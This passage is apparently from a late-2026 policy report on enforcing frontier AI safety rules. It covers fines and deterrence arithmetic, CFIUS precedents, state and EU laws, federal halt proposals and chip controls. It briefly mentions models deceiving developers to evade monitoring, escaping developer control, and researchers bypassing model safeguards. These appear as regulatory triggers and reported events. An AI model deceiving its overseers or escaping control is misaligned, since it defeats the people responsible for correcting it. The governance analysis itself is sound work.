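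A legislature can tie the maximum fine to the size of the breach instead of setting a fixed sum. The US Treasury can fine Americans who break its rules on investing in Chinese technology up to $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program*. If an investor would gain the whole value of a large deal by breaking the rules, the maximum fine deters when the chance of paying it is above 50%. A skipped safety test has no transaction value, so an AI regulator would need to base the fine on something else, such as the developer's revenue.

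### Why large fines can fail

A breach can be too profitable for any fine to deter. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so if it is worth $1 trillion and has a 28% chance of being punished, no fine can deter a breach that would bring it more than $280 billion. In the race model, cutting corners could be worth an extra $1 trillion.

Damages paid after a catastrophe have the same limit. Suppose the skipped test creates a one-in-5,000 chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss to the public is $2 billion, four times the developer's $500 million gain. But a developer worth $1 trillion can't pay more than that in damages, so its expected loss is at most $200 million and it still profits from skipping the test. The worst disasters may also leave no court able to collect damages.

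Fines also do little about honest mistakes. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe expects no disaster and may think it has followed every rule. A larger fine may make the developer check more carefully, but it still judges the results itself.

A fine leaves the developer to decide whether breaking the rule is worth the price, whereas a power to stop the release lets somebody else decide before the harm occurs. That person can also weigh losses that the developer would never have to pay. If a month's halt costs $500 million and gives people time to remove the danger, it is worth imposing whenever the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is above one in 20,000.

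The main argument for fines is that the developer usually knows its model better than a regulator does. A regulator who misjudges the danger may stop a harmless product, and American officials have already handled one halt badly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch off both models for everybody, and the public could not use Fable 5 for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

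The order came 24 hours after security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic complained that the department's letter gave no details of the danger. The legal basis was also doubtful, because it is unsettled whether the export law covers a foreigner who uses a model running on American servers. One of Anthropic's customers sued within two weeks. Rasser still wants the government to be able to act in emergencies. He proposes an agency with legal authority to do so, a standard way of evaluating models, and remedies milder than a complete shutdown.

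### Six conditions

The investment test and the arithmetic of fines together suggest what a safety rule needs before outsiders can rely on it:

1. Outsiders can check the duty. "Complete these tests before release" qualifies, while "take safety seriously" does not.
2. The developer cannot withhold the information needed to check it.
3. The person who decides whether there has been a breach does not depend on the developer for a job, a fee or future access.
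4. The consequence outweighs the gain from the breach, after allowing for the chance of escaping it, or else it stops the activity.
5. The response comes before the harm becomes irreversible.
6. The developer cannot rewrite the rule alone.

CFIUS has useful experience with most of these. It gathers information itself instead of relying on companies to volunteer it. According to Mondaq's *What CFIUS's 2025 Annual Report Means For Cross-Border Transactions*, CFIUS used tips, commercial databases, classified reports and other sources in 2025 to identify thousands of deals that companies might have failed to report. It opened 62 official inquiries and requested filings in nine cases. When its staff visit a company under an agreement, they interview executives and junior employees, inspect records and systems, and check who has access to what.

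A company cannot end such an agreement unilaterally, and the agreement binds later owners until it expires under its terms or CFIUS terminates it. CFIUS must periodically review its agreements and drop or amend those that have become outdated. In 2025 it terminated 23 agreements or conditions and substantially changed four. A rule can therefore keep up with technology without giving the company it binds the right to revise it. Anthropic had that right over its scaling policy, which it revised.

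CFIUS performs worst on speed. The Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video equipment, in February 2020 without notifying CFIUS. Officials first contacted the two companies in March 2024, by which time Jupiter's products were in use in military systems. *DOJ Sues To Enforce President Trump's Order* (Vesey, 2026) recounts that the companies rejected the terms CFIUS offered and refused to discuss abandoning the deal. Trump ordered Suirui to sell in July 2025. The company missed the deadline despite extensions, and the government sued in February 2026, the first lawsuit of its kind.

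That was 23 months after the first contact. At the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow about 80-fold in that period. The Commerce Department moved much faster against Anthropic, but with little sign of a careful review. A temporary halt can allow both quick action and careful review. CFIUS may suspend a pending deal while it investigates, so it can prevent harm before reaching a final decision. An AI regulator could have a similar power, with a deadline for giving reasons and a quick appeal.

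A rule that meets the six conditions at one company doesn't solve the problem if another company can opt out. Just Security objects to Trump's testing scheme because it cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Countries face the same problem. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too. So a national rule can be fully enforced at home and still lose support if foreign rivals race ahead.

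### Structural constraints

A halt order works only if someone carries it out. Anthropic switched off its own models in June, but Suirui kept Jupiter after Trump ordered it to sell. A structural constraint avoids this problem by making a breach impossible or unprofitable.

Whether a mechanism counts as enforcement depends on whom it is meant to constrain. A speed limiter constrains a lorry driver who cannot open the engine, but not an owner who can have it removed. Similarly, a lock in a developer's software may constrain its employees or an AI agent, but not a chief executive who can order its removal. To enforce a rule on the company itself, someone outside the company has to control whether the lock can be removed.

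In some investment agreements, CFIUS requires a foreign investor to be completely passive. A trustee then votes the investor's shares, so the investor can't use them to direct the company even if it later wants to. Similarly, the government has asked the court in the Suirui case to transfer Jupiter's assets to an independent fiduciary until Suirui sells them, according to Mondaq's *Unsheathing Its Sword*.

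A deposit could make a breach unprofitable without making it impossible. Suppose the developer had to hand over $600 million before training and got it back only after an independent body confirmed that it had completed the safety test. Skipping the test would bring in $500 million and forfeit $600 million, even if nobody investigated, because the developer would lose the deposit unless it proved that it had complied. An ordinary fine is not structural, because an official has to discover the breach and decide to act. The deposit could still fail if the body holding it accepted a forged test or gave in to pressure.

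Controls built into chips and data centres might enforce rules on computing power, as the trustee does on votes, if the developer does not hold the keys to them either.

### Four hard cases

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release and has an evaluator's full findings. But a board committee like this may not be a reliable enforcer, because the people who control a company can often replace its directors. Mondaq's *CFIUS Announces $60 Million Penalty And Debuts New Enforcement Website* describes a company whose agreement with CFIUS depended on a security committee of the board. The majority shareholders removed all the independent directors, which left the committee defunct, and CFIUS imposed an $8.5 million penalty in 2024.

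The committee in that case could not protect itself, but an outside authority could punish its removal. OpenAI's committee may have some similar protection, since the terms Delaware's attorney general announced include its power to halt releases. How much this protects the committee depends on whether the attorney general would act if OpenAI weakened it. No outside authority backs the board committees in the White House Accord, so they fail the conditions on independence and on rewriting the rule.

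An evaluator without a veto can still be part of an enforced rule. The auditors that CFIUS uses cannot block anything, and the nuclear industry's inspectors at INPO could not order the Peach Bottom plant to shut, but in both cases their findings could reach an authority that could act. METR and Transluce mainly report to the developer and, within limits, to the public. Giving them a veto would be one remedy. A simpler one would be a law requiring their findings to go to a regulator with the power to halt a release. Evaluators would then also not have to make decisions that voters may want an accountable official to make.

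A contract with a customer is binding, and a court can award damages without the developer's consent. A hospital could require a developer to test every update before installing it. Such a rule may be well enforced for ordinary failures, but it is much weaker protection against catastrophe, because the damages would usually reflect only the hospital's own losses, and the hospital and the developer can agree to drop the clause at any time. The customer may also not want the safeguard. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 when the company sought limits on how its models would be used.

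When officials never refuse a licence, the refusal rate alone cannot show whether the licence is a formality or works so well that nobody submits a bad application. In 2025 the president prohibited only two of the deals notified to CFIUS that year, out of 207 full notices and 140 shorter declarations. But companies withdrew 61 of the notices, nearly all after an investigation had begun, and did not refile seven of them, according to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. CFIUS also adopted conditions in connection with 25 notices. If an AI regulator approved every model without a withdrawal, a delay or a new condition, there would be much less reason to think its licence was changing anything.

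Officials can also refuse releases without a real licensing rule. *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes American export controls as a "de-facto licensing regime" in which officials decide which models the public may use. These officials can stop a release, but a developer that doesn't know what they require cannot comply in advance, and an outsider cannot tell whether they treat rivals alike. Such coercion may sometimes prevent harm, but it doesn't enforce a duty that can be checked.

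### Is enforcement a matter of degree?

Enforcement has degrees, like the qualities on Abbott and Snidal's scales. Some inspectors visit more often than others, some courts act faster, and no regulator catches every violator.

The deterrence condition can measure how well a rule is enforced. A rule deters breaches worth up to *p* × *F*, the chance of paying the fine times its size. With a 28% chance of paying a $1.8 billion fine, the limit is about $500 million, so the rule is well enforced against a shortcut worth $50 million but hardly enforced against one worth $5 billion. As the rewards of leading in AI grow, a rule can become unenforced even if its text, fines and inspectors stay the same.

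Cuts in monitoring can have the same effect. CFIUS made 79 site visits in 2024 and 40 in 2025, while the number of agreements it monitored stayed at about 240. If each visit was to a different company, the chance of a visit fell from about one in three to one in six. If visits also caught every breach they could, and breaches were caught no other way, a $1.8 billion fine would deter gains of up to about $590 million at the 2024 rate but only $310 million at the 2025 rate, which is below the $500 million in the example.

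CFIUS has other sources of information, so the real effect is smaller. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, asked whether companies would keep complying with fewer inspections, but noted that the 2025 figure was within the historical range. Monitoring already had problems before the cut. GAO, Congress's audit office, made five recommendations in *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* to strengthen CFIUS's ability to monitor and enforce its agreements, and the Treasury agreed with them.

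Consent is less a matter of degree, because the developer either can lawfully veto the consequence of breaking a rule or cannot. If it can, the scheme is only monitoring, however good the inspectors are. A weak inspectorate that can impose a small fine without the developer's consent is still enforcing the rule, though poorly. More money and staff could improve an inspectorate, but they would not remove a developer's veto.

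### Concealment and box-ticking

Another objection is that strict rules lead companies to hide violations. This can happen even when the fine looks large enough to deter them. In the example of the $1.8 billion fine, a 40% chance of paying it makes the expected penalty $720 million, which is more than the $500 million the developer would gain from the breach. But if the developer can halve that chance to 20% by spending $100 million on hiding the evidence, the expected penalty falls to $360 million. The total expected cost is then $460 million, so breaking the rule and hiding it becomes profitable.

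Regulators can respond by punishing concealment separately. If the fine doubled for a developer that hid a breach, a hidden breach would cost $820 million in total and would no longer be profitable. CFIUS does something like this. Its $60 million penalty against a telecommunications company was partly for failing to report some data breaches promptly, and it imposed a separate $1.25 million penalty over a filing that included forged documents and signatures. The objection still has a basis, since the threat of penalties did not stop these companies from hiding or misreporting facts.

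Honest errors need gentler treatment, because a regulator learns about many of them only if the company reports them. The Treasury's rules on investment in China include a process for voluntary disclosure. An AI regulator could similarly waive the fine for an accident that a developer reports within a day or two, while keeping the power to halt the activity. Developers would then be less afraid that reporting an incident only gives evidence to a prosecutor. The waiver would have to stop applying if a developer kept reporting the same preventable accident.

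Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because the duties that are easiest to check may not be the ones that matter most. The Treasury's first penalty under its China investment rules was $200,000 for a missing notification. The investment was worth only $92,478 and appears to have been permissible, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program*. A good defence of the penalty is that officials cannot assess deals they never hear about, but a company could file every form on time and still make a dangerous investment.

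For AI, a fixed list of tests would give developers an incentive to train models to pass those tests. A regulator could instead, for example, require developers to give evaluators access to each new model and let the evaluators choose the tests. Outsiders could check whether a developer had provided access, and the developer could not prepare for tests it hadn't seen. The evaluators would need enough skill to design good tests and enough independence to report results the developer dislikes.

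## How far current AI laws and bills are enforceable

If a frontier developer breaks its own published safety promises, California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union can impose much larger fines and take a model off its market, and Congress is considering proposals that would let American authorities stop a model too.

| Law | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum fine | Who can halt a model | Status in December 2026 |
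|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | $1 million per violation | No shutdown provision | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, with the framework "in detail" | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | No shutdown provision | Starts 1 January 2027 |
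| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California, plus a yearly audit | Independent auditor, state emergency agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | No shutdown provision | Audits start in January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission, within the EU | Commission's powers began in August 2026 |
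| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Do not deceive consumers | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually none for a first deception | A court can stop the deceptive practice | In force for decades |

### How a promise becomes a duty

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside evaluation, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use.

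California made guidance binding by requiring companies to follow the frameworks they write themselves. If a company commits in its framework to having outside experts test every new model before release, releasing one without that test is a violation, and the attorney general can sue.

A law that holds developers to their own written commitments gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose two companies release a model before outside experts have finished testing it. One had written that it would always wait for the results, and the other that it would seek outside testing where appropriate. The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although they did the same thing.

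Ambiguous wording has already caused one dispute. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

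A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the binding document. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption would probably cover a sincere promise that the company later drops.

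The law also does not stop a developer from weakening its framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind would now have to explain changes like those they made in 2025. Anthropic could still have ended its promise to pause, because it gave its reasons. A developer could apparently drop a requirement, release a model the next day and publish the change a few weeks later.

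The state can push developers towards more precise promises. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes as it puts the law into practice. The attorney general could argue that a framework made up of a few empty phrases doesn't describe the developer's approach and so doesn't comply. Unless courts accept that argument, a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. The Future of Life Institute found that frameworks grew as legal deadlines approached but still had "weak teeth", which is what one would expect from such a law.

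### What California finds out

SB 53 may do more to inform officials than to punish companies. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This gives officials some information about unreleased models, but only what the developers' own assessments found.

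The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer cannot stop them from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so. An employee can sue over retaliation, and once they show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Someone at OpenAI who could not speak freely to an outside assessor might still be able to take the same concern to the state.

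The duty to report incidents has a serious gap, because the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone. The only other incidents that count are harm from a catastrophic risk that has already materialised and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to produce it. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

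The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would depend on whether the agents had deceived the company in this way. An earlier version of the bill was broader, but legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The narrower categories are poorly suited to dangers where the first catastrophe could be irreversible, because officials can then learn in time only from near misses. Singer and colleagues also urge California to ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents.

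SB 53's fines, capped at $1 million per violation, are too small to deter a profitable breach. If a developer gained $500 million by skipping a test, it would have to pay the maximum fine for 500 violations to cancel out the gain. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents. Even if a court treated each of them as a violation of SB 53, the fines under that law could not exceed $80 million. A lawsuit can also expose internal documents and alarm customers, so the threat of one still gives developers some reason to comply.

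Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't. Outsiders may also find it hard to judge how well the law is working, because the Office of Emergency Services will anonymise the yearly summaries it must produce, starting in January 2027, of the incidents it reviews.

### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 was much stricter. It banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The ban would have applied whatever a company had written in its own framework.

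Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced most of the act with a close copy of SB 53. They also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

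New York still improved on California in several details. The replacement text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days, although the definition of an incident has the same gap. It also needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months.

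New York's biggest advantage may be the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers and can write rules under the RAISE Act. It could specify, for example, what a detailed description of a capability threshold must contain, and update that requirement as testing methods change. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicts that regulators will focus less on dictating how companies achieve safety than on making them show they have considered the risks. If the department takes that approach, its rules may improve companies' safety documents more than their precautions.

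Illinois went further than either state with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require such audits. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about twelvefold between December 2026 and January 2028.

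Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the developer must also publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit and give the full report to the state's emergency agency or attorney general on request. This improves on the White House Accord, whose auditors report only to the company. Depending on how Illinois interprets it, the rule on financial interests might also exclude firms with close business ties to a developer, such as Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

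Under Illinois SB 315, the auditor checks compliance with the framework requirements, so a vague framework leaves less to check. The developer hires the auditor, who cannot stop a release. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that Illinois requires incident reports within 72 hours, as New York does, and summaries of internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

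### What legislators removed

The strictest provisions failed to become law. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state, European and industry rules, found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. In July 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to require outside audits from 2030, but they later removed that requirement. They also cut the bill's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

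CSIS concludes that modest bills that match existing industry practice have become law, while more demanding ones have failed. The state laws are therefore most useful against a company that falls below common practice or abandons its own policy without saying so. They do much less to make companies adopt a precaution that none has taken because it costs too much.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues similarly see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to rules that may prove wrong. Both arguments are strong reasons for waiting to specify tests and safeguards, which become outdated quickly. They are weaker reasons for waiting to set fines and the power to halt a model, because a legislature can decide that a fine should exceed the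 profit from a breach without knowing how models will be built in 2028.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to full enforcement. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the Commission can also designate smaller models because of their capabilities.

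Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the Act still binds both companies.

The Code is more demanding than the American state laws. Signatories must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm, and these can include a serious security breach that hurt nobody. Signatories are also generally expected to get outside evaluations, with exceptions, although the Act does not require them. Signatories still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, so they keep some of the incentive to make vague promises. But the Commission can judge those decisions against duties in the Act, which the companies did not write.

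Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer that refuses access. It can require safeguards if it finds a serious systemic risk, and it can restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual sales of $60 billion, the maximum is $1.8 billion. If the chance of paying that fine exceeds about 28%, it is enough to deter a breach that would earn the developer $500 million.

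These powers may be slow to use. In December 2023, the Commission opened its first formal case under another technology law, the Digital Services Act, against the social network X. It fined the company €120 million two years later. At that pace, an AI case opened in August 2026 would lead to a fine in August 2028. The Commission could restrict a dangerous model sooner, but it would first need evidence about the model and officials able to evaluate it.

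The Commission's reach is also limited because the Act's duties apply to models placed on the European market. A model that a developer uses only internally in California may fall outside them, and a recall in Europe would not stop people from using a model elsewhere. But losing European customers would cost most frontier developers a great deal of money, which gives the Commission influence over companies it cannot shut down.

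### Broken promises as deception

The FTC can act against a company that misleads consumers, even where no AI law applies. It has to show that a statement was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that it mattered to their decisions. If a developer falsely advertised that independent experts had tested its model, the case would be fairly simple. Deception would be much harder to show if the developer had promised only to "strongly consider" a pause, or had openly withdrawn a promise before breaking it.

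The FTC usually responds to a company's first deception by ordering it not to do it again. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deception, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of making companies give up their profits. If the company later breaks the order, it can be fined about $53,000 for each violation, and a company with millions of users can commit many violations.

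Facebook's case shows both stages. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of deceiving users about their privacy and settled without a fine. Eight years later, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the resulting order. An order after a minor deception could make an AI developer's later promises much more reliable, but it would be little use if the first broken promise led to a catastrophe.

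### The federal proposals

Three of the main federal proposals would let someone outside a company stop a model, but they differ on how much proof that requires and who has to go to court.

| Proposal | When a halt is possible | Who decides | Effect on state law | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable risk, in the near term, of over 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides some state AI laws | Private draft shared with Congress |
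| Senate duty-of-care draft | The government judges a model unsafe, by a test still under negotiation | The government, but a company can challenge it in court | Overrides state AI laws | No text published by mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | The Commerce Secretary | Reworked version overrides only weaker laws | Under revision |

Anthropic based its draft bill on a framework it published in June, which covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists. An evaluator's warning would therefore reach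 an authority that could act on it, which is not currently required for warnings from METR and Transluce.

The department could ask a judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents leading developers have recently disclosed caused damage or deaths on the scale set in the bill. The department could still use the power without such an incident, because the test concerns foreseeable risk rather than harm already done.

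Much would depend on how likely the harm must be before a judge will approve a halt. If a judge wanted proof that a catastrophe was more likely than not, the government could not stop a model with a 10% chance of causing one. Yet a month's halt can be worth its cost at a far lower probability than that. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from hasty officials. Anthropic had no such protection in June, when the Commerce Department's order led it to switch off two models.

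Under the Senate draft, the government could block a release first, and the company would have to go to court to undo the decision. The model would presumably stay off the market during the case, whereas under Anthropic's draft the developer could presumably keep selling it until the judge ruled. That difference matters if the harm could happen within days. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power the government should have.

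The same draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A developer couldn't escape this duty by rewriting its framework. But "reasonable" is imprecise, so officials and courts would have to work out what it means, as they have with competition law. Blocking releases also wouldn't stop a company from using a model internally.

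The FRONTIER Act covers that case. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Secretary could therefore act before a model's release without first persuading a judge. As in Anthropic's draft, the word "imminent" in the bill could rule out action against a danger that officials think is real but months away.

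The June draft also proposed the strictest audits. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that licensed auditors would check large developers every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, a single violation would take 500 days to cost a developer $500 million, so the suspension power would do far more than the fine to stop a profitable release. The draft would have given the Commerce Department's testing centre $100 million a year, about what the nuclear industry's inspectorate spent in 2010.

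A separate bill would have created an AI Safety Board. Opponents blocked it on 29 September, the same day that Trump and the six executives signed their voluntary accord.

Crowell & Moring describe several more proposals. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown once a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents. That order could come too late to prevent the worst harms. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Officials would not have to prove that a particular model is dangerous, but they would still have to detect secret development.

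### Congress after the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. With Republicans in the minority, Thune will no longer control the Senate's agenda, nor Cruz its Commerce Committee.

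Democrats still cannot pass an AI law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than Democrats have. To override a Trump veto, they would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. If every Democrat agreed, that would still require up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Trahan may advance the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes when Lau and colleagues wrote. Her new version would require more incident reports, and would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. It would also override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, citing Trahan's office, that the bill Trahan and Obernolte introduced would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York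 and Illinois.

### The dispute over state law

Supporters of a single federal law want to spare companies from complying with conflicting state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that America's experience with other digital technologies shows that such a patchwork is costly and confusing. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who backed the June draft, warned that fifty different state laws could make the country fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. OpenAI has proposed writing the three state laws into federal law and then overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

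Differences between state laws have so far caused only modest problems for frontier safety. California and New York use the same revenue threshold and nearly identical definitions of catastrophic risk, and Illinois largely follows them. Illinois also lets compliance with equivalent federal rules satisfy some of its own requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The problems could grow if states began to require different tests or make separate decisions about releases. One federal halt order would also be simpler than fifty state ones, and more effective against a model available nationwide.

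Opponents fear that Congress would replace the state laws with something weaker. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation described state lawmakers as a backstop for tech accountability while Congress stalled. The June draft limited this danger because its override of state laws and its duties for developers would both expire after three years. But three years is a long time at the current pace of AI development, and a state could not close a gap in its frontier AI law during that time.

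A federal override of state laws would also leave fewer officials able to enforce the rules. A federal official's decision not to act doesn't stop California's attorney general from suing. If only the Commerce Department could act, a single decision there could leave every developer's breach unpunished. The state laws are too weak to deter a very profitable breach, but they give independent officials information and a right to sue. Under Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act, a state could keep a stricter law, so Illinois could still require its yearly audits even if Congress required less.

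## Constraints built into chips, data centres and system permissions

California's attorney general can sue a developer and the European Commission can take a model off the market, but both must first learn of a breach and decide to act. Structural constraints depend less on detecting breaches or deciding to enforce. A company with too few chips cannot train a frontier model, whatever it intends, and an AI agent with no access to a bank account cannot spend the money in it.

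### Why chips are the usual point of control

Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms in seconds, but a frontier model also needs thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. Few companies can supply these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. With these companies' help, officials could count the chips as they leave the factory.

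It is harder to know what people do with the chips afterwards. The same hardware can train a new model, run an existing one or forecast the weather. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so controls on training do little once someone has stolen the weights.

### How hardware controls would work

Registration has to come first, because regulators can't check chips they don't know about. Chipmakers would report what they sold and to whom, data centres would report what they held, and officials would look for sold chips that no data centre had reported. Some countries are starting to collect these records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and imports of GPUs, the main type of AI chip, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

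A location check shows whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. In one version, a trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after four milliseconds means the chip is within 400 kilometres of the computer. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer while the key stays in the chip.

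Nvidia already runs a system of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The system covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person. But it has not announced a penalty for customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also makes its money from the customers it monitors.

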